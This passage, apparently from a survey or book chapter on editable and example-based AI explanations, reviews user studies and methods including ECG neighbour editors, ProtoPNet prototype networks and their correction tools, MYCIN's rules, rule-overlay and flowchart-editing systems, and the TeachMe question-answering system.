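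*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) reports a later experiment with 98 people that changed how the system chose the examples. An average image of each digit was made by taking the median of every pixel across its training images. The system then picked the three images closest to this average in the regions that most influenced the network's prediction. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, these examples looked less like the digit being classified and more like typical members of the predicted class, so the mismatch was easier to see when the prediction was wrong.

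Participants gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49 with the typical examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours. Ratings of correct labels hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). A closer match is therefore not always a better explanation, because an image that closely resembles a misread digit makes the mistake look reasonable. A typical image gives the viewer a standard to check the digit against.

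### Inventing the missing steps

Interviews suggest how people use a few cases to explain a whole system. For *EUCA*, a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people and showed them paper cards illustrating possible explanations for four imaginary AI tools. The tools estimated house prices, predicted diabetes, drove a car and identified birds.

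Participants understood the similar cases at once. One noted that the cards did not show how the AI reached its decision, but Jin and colleagues observed that people made up a process by comparing the cases. In the loan example, a reader who sees two refused applicants with low incomes will easily imagine that the AI applies a simple income threshold.

The comparison could also affect people emotionally. A 33-year-old participant had thought she was unlikely to get diabetes, but she said that a card about someone with the disease who sounded much like her "kind of got me in the gut". Cards with conflicting outcomes confused some participants, who wanted a single answer. But removing the conflict could also remove a useful warning, because in the income and profession tasks, people learned from past mistakes not to rely on the AI.

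Participants also misunderstood rules. Several thought the rules explained the logic of the AI's decisions, but some thought they were instructions that people had given the AI. The cards only illustrated possible designs, so the interviews show how people interpreted the explanations but not whether their interpretations were correct.

### Stretching a heartbeat

People rely less on their first interpretation if they can test it. Experts have rarely been able to do this with examples in studies of medical AI. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical image classifiers that compare new images with learned examples, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people, and only one involved clinicians.

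A system for reading heartbeats offers doctors such a test. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built it around a neural network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal types. The interface works as follows:

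1. It takes the activations in the network's last hidden layer, a list of 32 numbers, and finds the 50 training heartbeats with the closest lists.
2. It displays how many of the 50 belong to each type and uses the most common type as its prediction.
3. It arranges them by similarity and lets the user lay their traces over each other to compare them.
4. It lets the user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the new heartbeat, or a chosen part of it.
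5. It runs the altered heartbeat through the same network and displays the new neighbours below the old ones, with lines between neighbours that appear in both sets.

Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the neighbours with and without the editor. They also tried a more conventional display, which highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most to the prediction and gave the prediction's probability. Each version showed 12 heartbeats, four of them with wrong predictions. The table gives the average share of predictions that participants accepted.

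| | Highlights and probability | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones, and half of them talked themselves out of a correct first impression after seeing the prediction. With the neighbours, they were more likely to ask for more information, especially if the overlaid traces varied a lot. They could see all the types among the 50 neighbours, including any that contradicted the prediction. The editor did not further reduce acceptance of wrong predictions, but with 14 participants and four wrong predictions per version, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

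The editor added a way to test a guess. One physician suspected that the system had classified a heartbeat as ventricular ectopic, one of the abnormal types, because it was narrow. The physician expected that stretching the heartbeat would lead the system to classify it as normal, and most of the new neighbours were normal. This is a what-if query, like entering an income of 35 thousand in the loan example, but the user also sees which stored cases come closer and which drop away.

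The result made the physician more confident in the original label, though it showed only that width affected the system's output for this heartbeat. Another participant expected ventricular beats to have a *broad* main spike. An edit can confirm a guess about the model without showing that the model's reasoning is medically sound.

Other edits gave surprising results. When some participants altered a heartbeat to resemble one of the abnormal types, the neighbours became more normal. Normal heartbeats made up 89 percent of the training data, and the network had learned less about the rare types. Participants responded sensibly by relying less on the system in these cases, but they could not tell what had caused the results. The medical students often had no specific guess to test and did not use the editor.

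Several participants made small changes to see how stable a prediction was. One, a medical student, saw the prediction for a heartbeat switch quickly from abnormal to normal and began to doubt whether the system could tell the two apart. A doctor with the same doubt could overrule the prediction for one patient but could not use the editor to improve how the network distinguishes them, because the stretched heartbeat does not enter the training data and the network's parameters stay the same.

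## Image classifiers that decide by comparison with prototypes

A prototype network compares each new image with a fixed set of prototypes from its training, whereas the heartbeat system searched all of its training data for neighbours. Each prototype has a weight in the decision, so someone who can change those weights can change how the network labels every later image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

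### How ProtoPNet labels a photograph

Each ProtoPNet prototype is a small part of a training image, such as the head of one species. The network labels a new photograph in five steps:

1. An ordinary image-recognition network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. ProtoPNet stores each prototype as a list of the same length. It calculates the squared distance, *d*², between each prototype and each of the 49 patches.
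3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε)).
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching patch.
5. For each class, it multiplies these scores by the class's weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total wins.

The constant ε keeps the similarity score finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores about 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.69.

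Suppose a network has two classes, gull and crow, with two prototypes each. One gull prototype shows only sea, because most of the gulls in the training photographs were flying over water. The network then receives a photograph of a crow over the sea.

| Prototype | Counts towards | *d*² to best patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull's head | gull | 1 | 0.69 |
| Stretch of sea | gull | 0.1 | 2.40 |
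| Crow's beak | crow | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Crow's wing | crow | 0.5 | 1.10 |

If every weight is 1, gull scores 3.09 and crow scores 2.89, so the network wrongly answers "gull". If someone removes the sea prototype, gull drops to 0.69, crow stays at 2.89, and the answer becomes "crow".

The published network works the same way, with 10 prototypes per species. For example, it correctly identified a red-bellied woodpecker after matching the bird's head to one prototype with a score of 6.499 and its wing to another with a score of 4.392.

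Training has three stages. In the first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The network adjusts its parameters and prototypes so that each training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and far from those of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so the picture a user sees matches the numbers the network uses for comparison. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a gull because it does not look like a crow".

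Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher, so using prototypes sacrificed little accuracy on this task.

### What the comparisons do not reveal

ProtoPNet meets Dodge's condition for showing similar cases, because the comparisons it shows are part of its computation. A user who sees all the scores and weights can check the sum by hand. But the first step, which turns patches into numbers, is as opaque as in any other neural network. In the crow example, the score of 2.40 might reflect the colour of the water, its ripples or the grain of the photograph. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore proposed a method for explaining the prototypes.

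Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They took correctly labelled bird photographs and added noise too faint for people to notice. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. With the noise added, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still classified the species correctly. Using 200 photographs for each of two networks, the researchers could move the match for at least one of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 99.5 percent of the photographs for one network and 93 percent for the other.

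Such noise is unlikely to occur by accident, but their second test used ordinary JPEG compression. They compressed the training images of half the species, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. The networks labelled 80 to 82 percent of test photographs correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 percent when none were. Similarity scores also fell sharply for photographs that look almost the same to people. The networks had evidently learned to recognize traces of compression, but a user would have seen only matching heads and wings.

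Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the first test to 34 and 27 percent, but lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, raised accuracy on uncompressed photographs to between 76 and 78 percent and made the scores steadier.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested how well people can use the matches. In one task, 50 participants saw a bird photograph with ProtoPNet's matches for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73 percent of the right predictions, but also 54 percent of the wrong ones. In another task, 50 participants saw the matches for four possible species, without the names, and tried to pick the correct one. For photographs that the network had labelled correctly, they succeeded 54.5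 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The matches therefore helped people somewhat, but not enough to catch errors reliably.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the network's scores. This does not strongly show that people and the network judge similarity differently. In one task, the correlation was 0.52 in the expected direction (p = 0.12), and a correlation that large misses significance only in a small sample. The study also hid the scores and weights to keep the task manageable, so participants could not check how they add up to the network's decision, which is the most transparent part of the design.

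*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The experiments on noise and compression cast doubt only on the third reason.

### When the strongest match is not enough

Users rarely see the full sum, because ProtoPNet's usual explanation shows only the prototypes with the highest similarity. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that two images can have the same explanation and get different labels. Their example is an imaginary network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins.

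| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, royal scores 115 and emperor 47. For the second, emperor scores 137 and royal 115. The royal's beak is the strongest match in both, so a user who sees only that match gets the same reason for two different answers. In the loan example, one refusal was consistent with two different rules, whereas here the user knows which network made the decision but sees too little of the calculation to tell why the answers differ.

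Soria and colleagues propose showing enough comparisons to guarantee the label. For the first penguin, the two strongest matches are enough. If the royal's beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores more than 3, royal wins by at least 95 to 81. For real networks, they calculate such limits from the distances between prototypes, since a patch very close to one prototype cannot also be close to another that is far from the first. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the approach to networks that measure similarity in other ways. But the guarantee only concerns the scores, and the network could still have produced the score of 8 from compression noise.

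### Prototypes with clearer meanings

In later designs, each prototype is meant to represent one thing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used one, PIP-Net, in which prototypes compete for each patch so that ideally only one matches it. Different classes can share a prototype, and all weights are zero or positive, so a match can add evidence for a class but never count against it. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with ten patches, which makes it easier for the user to see what they have in common. Sometimes the patches have too little in common, as when a single prototype covers both throats and heads of different colours.

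*OPAL* (2026) mentions another design, LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape but first needs a second model to find the parts of the object. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) covers features such as horns and facial markings, which do not fit into a rectangle. Each of its prototypes is a set of patches that can have any shape, and its last layer is still a sum with no negative weights.

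*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns every image patch to exactly one of 1,024 visual concepts and allows at most 16 concepts per image. A separate code records how a concept varies, so different kinds of wheel can all count as wheels. The method reached 83.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 83.4 percent for the network it builds on. However, a small neural network combines the concepts before the image is labeled, so a user cannot work out the result by adding up scores, as they can with ProtoPNet.

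### Marking prototypes to forget or keep

If a prototype shows only sea, a user can see the mistake without understanding the network's features. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built ProtoPDebug to turn that observation into a correction. A session works as follows:

1. For each prototype, the system shows the training images that match it best, with the matching areas highlighted.
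2. The user marks a match as something to forget, such as a patch of sky, or as something to keep. A ban can apply to one class or to all of them.
3. The system cuts out the marked areas and stores them in two lists.
4. It trains the network further, with two additions to the usual training objective. One penalizes prototypes that respond to anything on the "forget" list, and the other rewards them for responding to what is on the "keep" list.
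5. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to forget.

In one test, researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three of five bird species, using a different colour for each. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned to recognize the squares and did badly on test images without them. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean images. A rival method, in which people mark the irrelevant pixels of individual images, did worse even with every training image marked. Marking a prototype takes less work because the mark applies to the square wherever it appears.

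Natural backgrounds took more work, because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another. For one species, the network relied on tree branches before the correction and on a chain after it. Two rounds of corrections removed all the unwanted prototypes for five species. The average F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into a number from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays, where networks often detect COVID-19 from labels and other traces of how a hospital made the image, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still far too low for diagnosis.

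The corrections last because they change the network's parameters. However, the user has to wait for training to finish, and a penalty makes a prototype less likely to return but doesn't prevent it. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious user could corrupt the model, and recommend giving access only to people the operator trusts.

### Switching to another accurate model

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by preparing many alternatives in advance. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. The paper's system, Proto-RSet, lets a user remove a prototype or require a minimum weight for it, and switches to a model from the set that meets the request.

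Finding every good ProtoPNet would be impossible, so the researchers train one and keep its image network and its prototypes fixed. Only the weights in the final sum, *w*, can vary, and each prototype counts only towards its own class. The researchers find the best weights, *w*\*, and estimate how the loss (the error on the training data, plus a small penalty for large weights) rises as the weights move away from them:

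loss(*w*) ≈ loss(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*)

*H* is the Hessian, as in the influence formula. The set contains all weights for which this estimate stays below a limit, usually 10 percent above the lowest loss. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on *w*\*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves only a flat slice of the ellipsoid. The slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can then remove another prototype the same way. If the slice is empty, every model in the set uses that prototype, and the system reports this.

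The gull and crow example shows why the other weights have to change when one is set to zero. Suppose the best weight for each gull prototype, the sea and the head, is 1, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. Suppose also that the crow weights stay fixed and the loss rises by 0.1(*a*² + 1.6*ab* + *b*²) when the sea's weight changes by *a* and the head's by *b*. Setting the sea's weight to zero makes *a* = −1. The loss then rises to 0.60, over the limit, if the head's weight stays at 1, but only to 0.536 if the head's weight increases to 1.8, so the model with the larger head weight is in the set.

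The difference matters for a gull photographed over the sea with its head partly turned away. Suppose its head scores 1.10 and each crow prototype scores 0.69. If the sea is deleted and nothing else changes, crow wins by about 1.4 to 1.1. If the head's weight is also set to 1.8, gull wins by about 2.0 to 1.4, and the crow in the first photograph still gets the right label. Donnelly and colleagues observed similar shifts in real networks. When they removed one prototype, the weight of another roughly doubled.

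They tested the method with six image networks on each of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs). Computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the first ProtoPNet was ready. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes from each network. Each removal took at most a few seconds and did not reduce accuracy. Deleting the prototypes and re-optimizing all the other weights also preserved accuracy but took far longer.

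### What happened when people removed prototypes

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species and trained a network with 1,509 prototypes. They asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 people who finished, they excluded 20 who had found too few of these prototypes or had removed more than two from images without a square. The remaining 31 took 33.6 minutes on average. The researchers then used four methods to apply each person's choices.

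| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points against 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining only the last layer did almost as well as Proto-RSet on these two measures, but it did not guarantee that the removed prototypes stayed out of the decision. After applying one participant's choices, the researchers counted the prototypes that still focused on squares. ProtoPDebug's model had 21 and Proto-RSet's had 7, all of which the participant had overlooked.

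Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, although the researchers had identified only 27 that clearly depended on the squares. Some of the others may have been borderline cases, but people probably removed useful prototypes as well. Even so, accuracy hardly fell. The removals made the network's reasons more acceptable but did not improve its accuracy at recognizing birds, even though the test photographs contained no squares.

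The limit on the loss can also work against the user, because it depends on the training data. If a misleading feature is useful throughout that data, the limit may prevent the system from removing it. The researchers therefore raised the limit to 20 percent for the user study. In a network that classifies skin lesions, 10 of the 21 prototypes seemed to duplicate others or to focus on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 percent, but the system reported that the tenth had to stay. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

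This warning is useful, but it does not mean that the prototype is medically sound. The network may have had no better prototypes to rely on. The researchers later added 25 random patches from the training images as new prototypes. They could then remove all ten of the original suspect prototypes, along with nine unsuitable new ones, and accuracy returned to 70.4 percent.

### Splitting and adding prototypes

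Removing a prototype is a crude fix when only part of it is wrong. Michalski and colleagues built YoursProtoP to split PIP-Net prototypes that mix two features, such as throats and heads. The user sorts some of the prototype's patches into two groups. The system copies the prototype and its weights, then trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to the other, at first changing nothing else in the network. It then gives the two prototypes new weights in the final sum, so the network could end up relying more on throats than on heads.

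This correction goes further into the network than changing a weight, because it alters which patches match a prototype. It still relies on the network's existing features, so it can work only if those features differ between throats and heads.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes models that predict human-named concepts by comparing parts of an image with prototypes. Users can make lasting changes by editing or removing prototypes, or by supplying images to add new ones. They can also correct a single comparison, for instance by stating that a part of the image most resembles a different prototype, but the model will make its own comparison again for the next image.

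### What users cannot express with prototypes

In ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet, a correction applies to every later image as long as the operator keeps using the corrected model. Once the sea prototype is removed, for example, water no longer adds to the gull score through it. Deleting a record from a vote of neighbours had a much narrower effect. But removing a prototype with Proto-RSet leaves the image network unchanged, so the network still responds to water, and a prototype of a gull's head may include some of the sea behind it.

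How the score is calculated also limits what a user can ask for. Suppose an ornithologist wants a gull-head prototype to count only if its similarity to the photograph is at least 1.5. No weight can express this threshold, because a weight multiplies weak and strong matches alike. With a weight of 1.8, a poor match of 0.69 still adds about 1.2 to the gull score. Proto-RSet lets a user set a minimum weight for the prototype, but this does not require a good match in the photograph.

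Exceptions are a problem for a similar reason. The ornithologist might want the sea to count as evidence for a gull unless a crow's beak is visible. In a weighted sum, the sea adds the same amount whether there is a beak or not. A negative weight on the beak would lower the gull score over the sea, but also over land. ProtoPDebug can restrict a ban to certain classes, so that snow can count as evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf", but it can't restrict a ban to certain circumstances, such as when a crow's beak is visible.

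Prototypes cannot represent some concepts. For example, two species may differ mainly in size, which a small patch does not show. ProtoPNet also keeps only the best match for each prototype and discards its position, so the class score is the same whether the image shows one crest or two, and whether the head is above or below the wing. Adding a prototype helps only if a patch can show the concept and the network's features distinguish it from others. If the features for two kinds of beak are nearly identical, any prototype that matches one will also match the other.

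## Explanations written as rules that users can rewrite

An ornithologist who cannot express an exception through prototypes can easily write one as a rule, such as "count the sea as evidence for a gull unless a crow's beak is visible". If a program decides by following written rules, those rules also explain its decisions, so a user who rewrites the explanation changes what the program does next. Most current models do not work this way, and researchers have looked for other ways to let users control them by editing rules.

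### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing serious infections and choose drugs to treat them. It used several hundred if-then rules based on medical experts' knowledge. Under one rule, if a patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, MYCIN assigned a strength of 0.7 out of 1 to the conclusion that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*.

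During a consultation, MYCIN asked the doctor for facts about the patient. If the doctor typed "why", it displayed the rule for which it needed the fact. If the doctor asked "how" it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules that had led there. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules MYCIN used. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

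*The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a program with three parts, which advised the doctor, explained the advice, and let experts update the program's knowledge. An expert who disagreed with a rule in an explanation could therefore change that rule, but experts usually needed a programmer's help because many of them knew nothing about programming.

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS to do the programmer's job. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1977) describes how it helped experts add rules through a dialogue in a restricted form of English. In an example continued in *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), an expert notices that the program has identified the wrong organisms, uses its explanations to find the problem, and adds a new rule. The new rule then applies to every later patient who meets its conditions.

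But a rule can be faithful and still leave out what an editor needs to know. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* reports that MYCIN's explanations helped students surprisingly little when a teaching program reused them. The rules left out the disease models and strategies behind them, and the reasons they held. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight omits the reason, which is that the drug can stain growing teeth. Someone who sees only the rule cannot tell whether eight is the right age or whether an exception would be safe.

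### A layer of edited rules over an unchanged model

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, let users edit rules for a model that does not contain any. A separate program first learns two short sets of rules, one for each outcome, that approximately reproduce the model's predictions. Suppose a lender wants to raise its minimum age:

1. The system explains an approval with a rule: the applicant is over 26, earns more than 50 thousand and has a master's degree.
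2. The user changes "over 26" to "over 30", and the system stores both versions.
3. A 28-year-old who meets the other two conditions applies, and the model approves her. She satisfies the old rule but not the new one.
4. The system changes her age to 25, just below the old threshold, and runs the unchanged model again.
5. If the model now refuses, the system returns that refusal, together with the user's rule.

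The alteration, *t*, has to meet this condition:

*e*′(*x*) = 1 exactly when *e*(*t*(*x*)) = 1

Here *x* is the application, and *e* and *e*′ are the original and edited rules, which equal 1 when an application satisfies them. The 28-year-old fails the edited rule, so her altered application must fail the original one, and it does because her age is changed to 25. If the user had relaxed the threshold instead, the system would have raised some applicants' ages.

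The system could refuse everyone who fails the new rule, but the model also uses facts that the rule does not mention. If it approves the applicant even at 25, her age was probably not what got her the loan. Daly and colleagues offer two settings for this case. Under a "soft constraint", the system follows the model's second answer, so she still gets the loan. Under a "hard constraint", it always follows the user's rule, which suits legal requirements.

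In the soft setting, a user's edit can fail to change the decision because the displayed rule only approximates the model. Suppose the model's real threshold for people like this applicant is 24. Changing her age to 25 then has no effect, and the system approves her despite the edit. The system cannot determine whether her age was unimportant or the "26" in the rule was slightly wrong. Teso and colleagues list honouring feedback among the principles for such systems, since users whose feedback has no effect may stop giving it. A soft constraint can violate this principle without the user knowing why.

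Daly and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets: tic-tac-toe positions, banknotes, breast tumours and calls from a bank's marketing campaign. In place of human users, they used a program whose rules came from all of the data, apparently including the test cases, so its corrections were probably better than a real person's.

Soft edits improved the model's accuracy between retrainings and usually worked better than hard ones. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, as expected for a game with exact rules. In a harder test, the researchers trained the model on just 2 percent of the data and never retrained it. Another model, which they kept retraining on newly labelled examples, soon became more accurate than the model with soft edits, but hard edits soon produced better accuracy than retraining. A soft edit relies on the model's second answer, which is of little use if the model has learned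 almost nothing.

Daly and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that edits would not conflict. One loan officer might want to approve everyone over 26 with a master's degree, while another wants to refuse everyone in a certain occupation, and an applicant could fit both rules. They suggested that a real system would need to show users which other rules an edit affects. They see the overlay as a patch that works immediately and can be used until developers build the new policy into the model's training.

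Other systems turn corrections into training data from the start. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) addresses models that are "right for the wrong reasons", such as one that recognizes a shoe by a patch in the corner of the picture. The system shows which parts of the input mattered, and the user marks those that should not have. The system then makes copies of the input with those parts randomized and the label unchanged, and retrains the model on them. In a test on 70,000 pictures of clothing containing misleading patches, adding one such copy per training image raised accuracy from 48 to 82 percent. The corrections in this test were simulated and always right. Such corrections are also less expressive than rules, because a user can tell the model to ignore something but not to apply a threshold.

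### Turning a flowchart into a neural network

With the overlay, the rules and the model remain separate. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, present CoExplain, which converts a user's rules into a neural network. The user sees a decision tree drawn as a flowchart and can add, remove or change its tests. CoExplain works in three modes:

- **Read:** It trains a decision tree to imitate the neural network and displays the tree.
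- **Write:** It converts the tree that the user has written or edited into a network with the same logic.
- **Enhance:** It trains that network on data, extracts a new tree, and displays it beside the user's own. The user can accept all of it, parts of it or nothing.

The conversion represents each test by a pair of artificial neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". Two formulas then combine the results:

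both tests true: max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

at least one route true: min(1, *r*₁ + *r*₂)

In the loan example, applicants qualify for approval under Rule A if they have an income of at least 50 thousand, or an income of at least 30 thousand and no missed payments. In simplified form, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes the following.

| Applicant | Income ≥ 30 (*p*) | No missed payments (*q*) | Both (*r*₁) | Income ≥ 50 (*r*₂) | Output |
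|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 thousand, none missed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 35 thousand, none missed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 45 thousand, one missed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 60 thousand, none missed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |

The threshold of 30 thousand is a single adjustable number in the network. In the more cautious form of enhancement, training can change only such thresholds, and users can lock any they want to keep. The other form can also add, remove and rearrange tests. Two sliders control how closely the new tree must match the user's own, one for predictions and one for structure. Chen and colleagues call the conversion exact, but training requires neurons that switch gradually instead of abruptly, so the network's output can be blurred near a threshold.

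### What happened when people edited the rules

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 students on three prediction tasks: whether someone has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease. Fifteen students could only read the AI's decision tree. Fourteen wrote and edited rules without help, and another 14 used CoExplain with its enhancements.

The researchers split the data for each task into two parts with different distributions. They trained the AI on one part and used the other to produce a "guideline" rule, which they gave participants as background knowledge, so participants started with different knowledge from the AI's. In each task, participants saw 20 cases and predicted the AI's decision, first without the explanation and then with it. The table shows the average results.

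| | Read only | Edit without help | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions predicted with explanation: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| The same: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| The same: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time (minutes) | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

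People who could edit were much better at predicting the AI, even before they saw the explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Another, simpler reason is that the groups were predicting different AIs, because those who edited had replaced the AI's rules with their own. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result shows that editing can make a model more predictable to the person who edits it, but not that it helps people understand the original model.

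When users edited the rules without help, the AI's accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points on the kind of data it was trained on and rose by about 22 on the guideline data, though the overall difference between the groups on the guideline data was not statistically significant. Whether such edits improve a model depends on which data its future cases resemble. If a lender's policy has changed, the user's rule may be the better guide.

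Enhancement recovered about half of the lost accuracy and halved the editing time. It was also quicker than labelling data. On the heart disease task, the researchers estimated that a person would need about 16 minutes to label the 148 patients required for an ordinary network to match CoExplain, assuming 6.6 seconds per patient.

### When the user is wrong

Chen and colleagues warn that if users lack knowledge or misread a rule, the AI can reinforce their mistaken reasoning. Someone who writes a wrong rule about cholesterol will then see predictions that follow it in case after case. One participant said, "It's like the AI 'thinks' how I do", and another said that the AI's predictions matched his own and that he could trust them. This agreement is not independent evidence that the rule is right, because the AI got the rule from the user. The warning comes from the interviews, and the study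 did not measure how often people became more confident in a mistake.

Enhancement offers some protection, because it compares the user's rules with data and suggests changes. But participants accepted about 90 percent of these, some seemingly without much thought. One explained that "the AI will just give me a better one". If the training data contain the problem the user was trying to correct, accepting the AI's suggestions may bring it back.

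### Sentences that a program can parse

A controlled language combines the precise meaning of a flowchart with the sentences most people would rather read. It is a restricted form of English in which a program can translate every sentence into a logical rule and every rule into a sentence. *Generating and Modifying Natural Language Explanations* (Salam, Schwitter and Orgun, 2021) uses one in HESIP, a system that explains image labels.

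A neural network labels an image. HESIP then picks similar images, records which objects they contain and how the objects are arranged, and learns a rule that separates the images the network classifies as good examples from the others. A grammar turns the rule into a sentence. In one case, the sentence stated that an object is a potted plant if it contains a pot and a plant and the pot is *on* the plant. The user changed "on" to "under" in an editor that suggested permitted words. The same grammar turned the new sentence back into a rule. HESIP then found the difference, corrected its records of the example images, and learned a new rule.

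The loan applicant's rewritten sentence could have meant several things, but each edit in a controlled language has only one meaning. Users can still make mistakes. If a user changes "a green object" to "a pink object" at the start of a sentence, "the green object" later in the sentence no longer refers to anything, but the editor accepts it because the grammar is correct.

HESIP generated correct explanations for 310 of 382 test images of potted plants. Of the 72 wrong explanations, 53 were wrong only about the relation between the objects, and editing fixed all 53. Two others were for images that showed no pot, and the rest had incomplete rules that the researchers could not repair by editing. The 53 fixes are less impressive than they seem because HESIP writes the user's correction into all the positive examples before it learns the new rule, so the new explanation naturally repeats it.

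Editing the sentence does not change the neural network that labels the image. If the network labels a bottle as a potted plant, it will still do so after the user corrects the sentence.

### Storing corrected facts

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a question-answering system built at the Allen Institute for AI and based on a language model. TeachMe uses ordinary sentences that affect later answers. For each possible answer, the model generates a short "proof", a few facts from which the answer should follow. TeachMe queries the model to check that it labels each fact as true, then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

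In one example, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered that it can, because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answered yes, but its reason was now that magnets attract copper. The user marked this as false, and the answer changed to no. TeachMe stored the corrections, so when someone later asked about a copper pan, it retrieved the fact that magnets do not attract copper and answered correctly.

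TeachMe never changes the model's parameters. It searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the new question, adds them to the model's input, and makes the model try proofs that start with each one. The stored sentences work like an objection in a chat or an edited chain of thought, except that they also carry over to later conversations.

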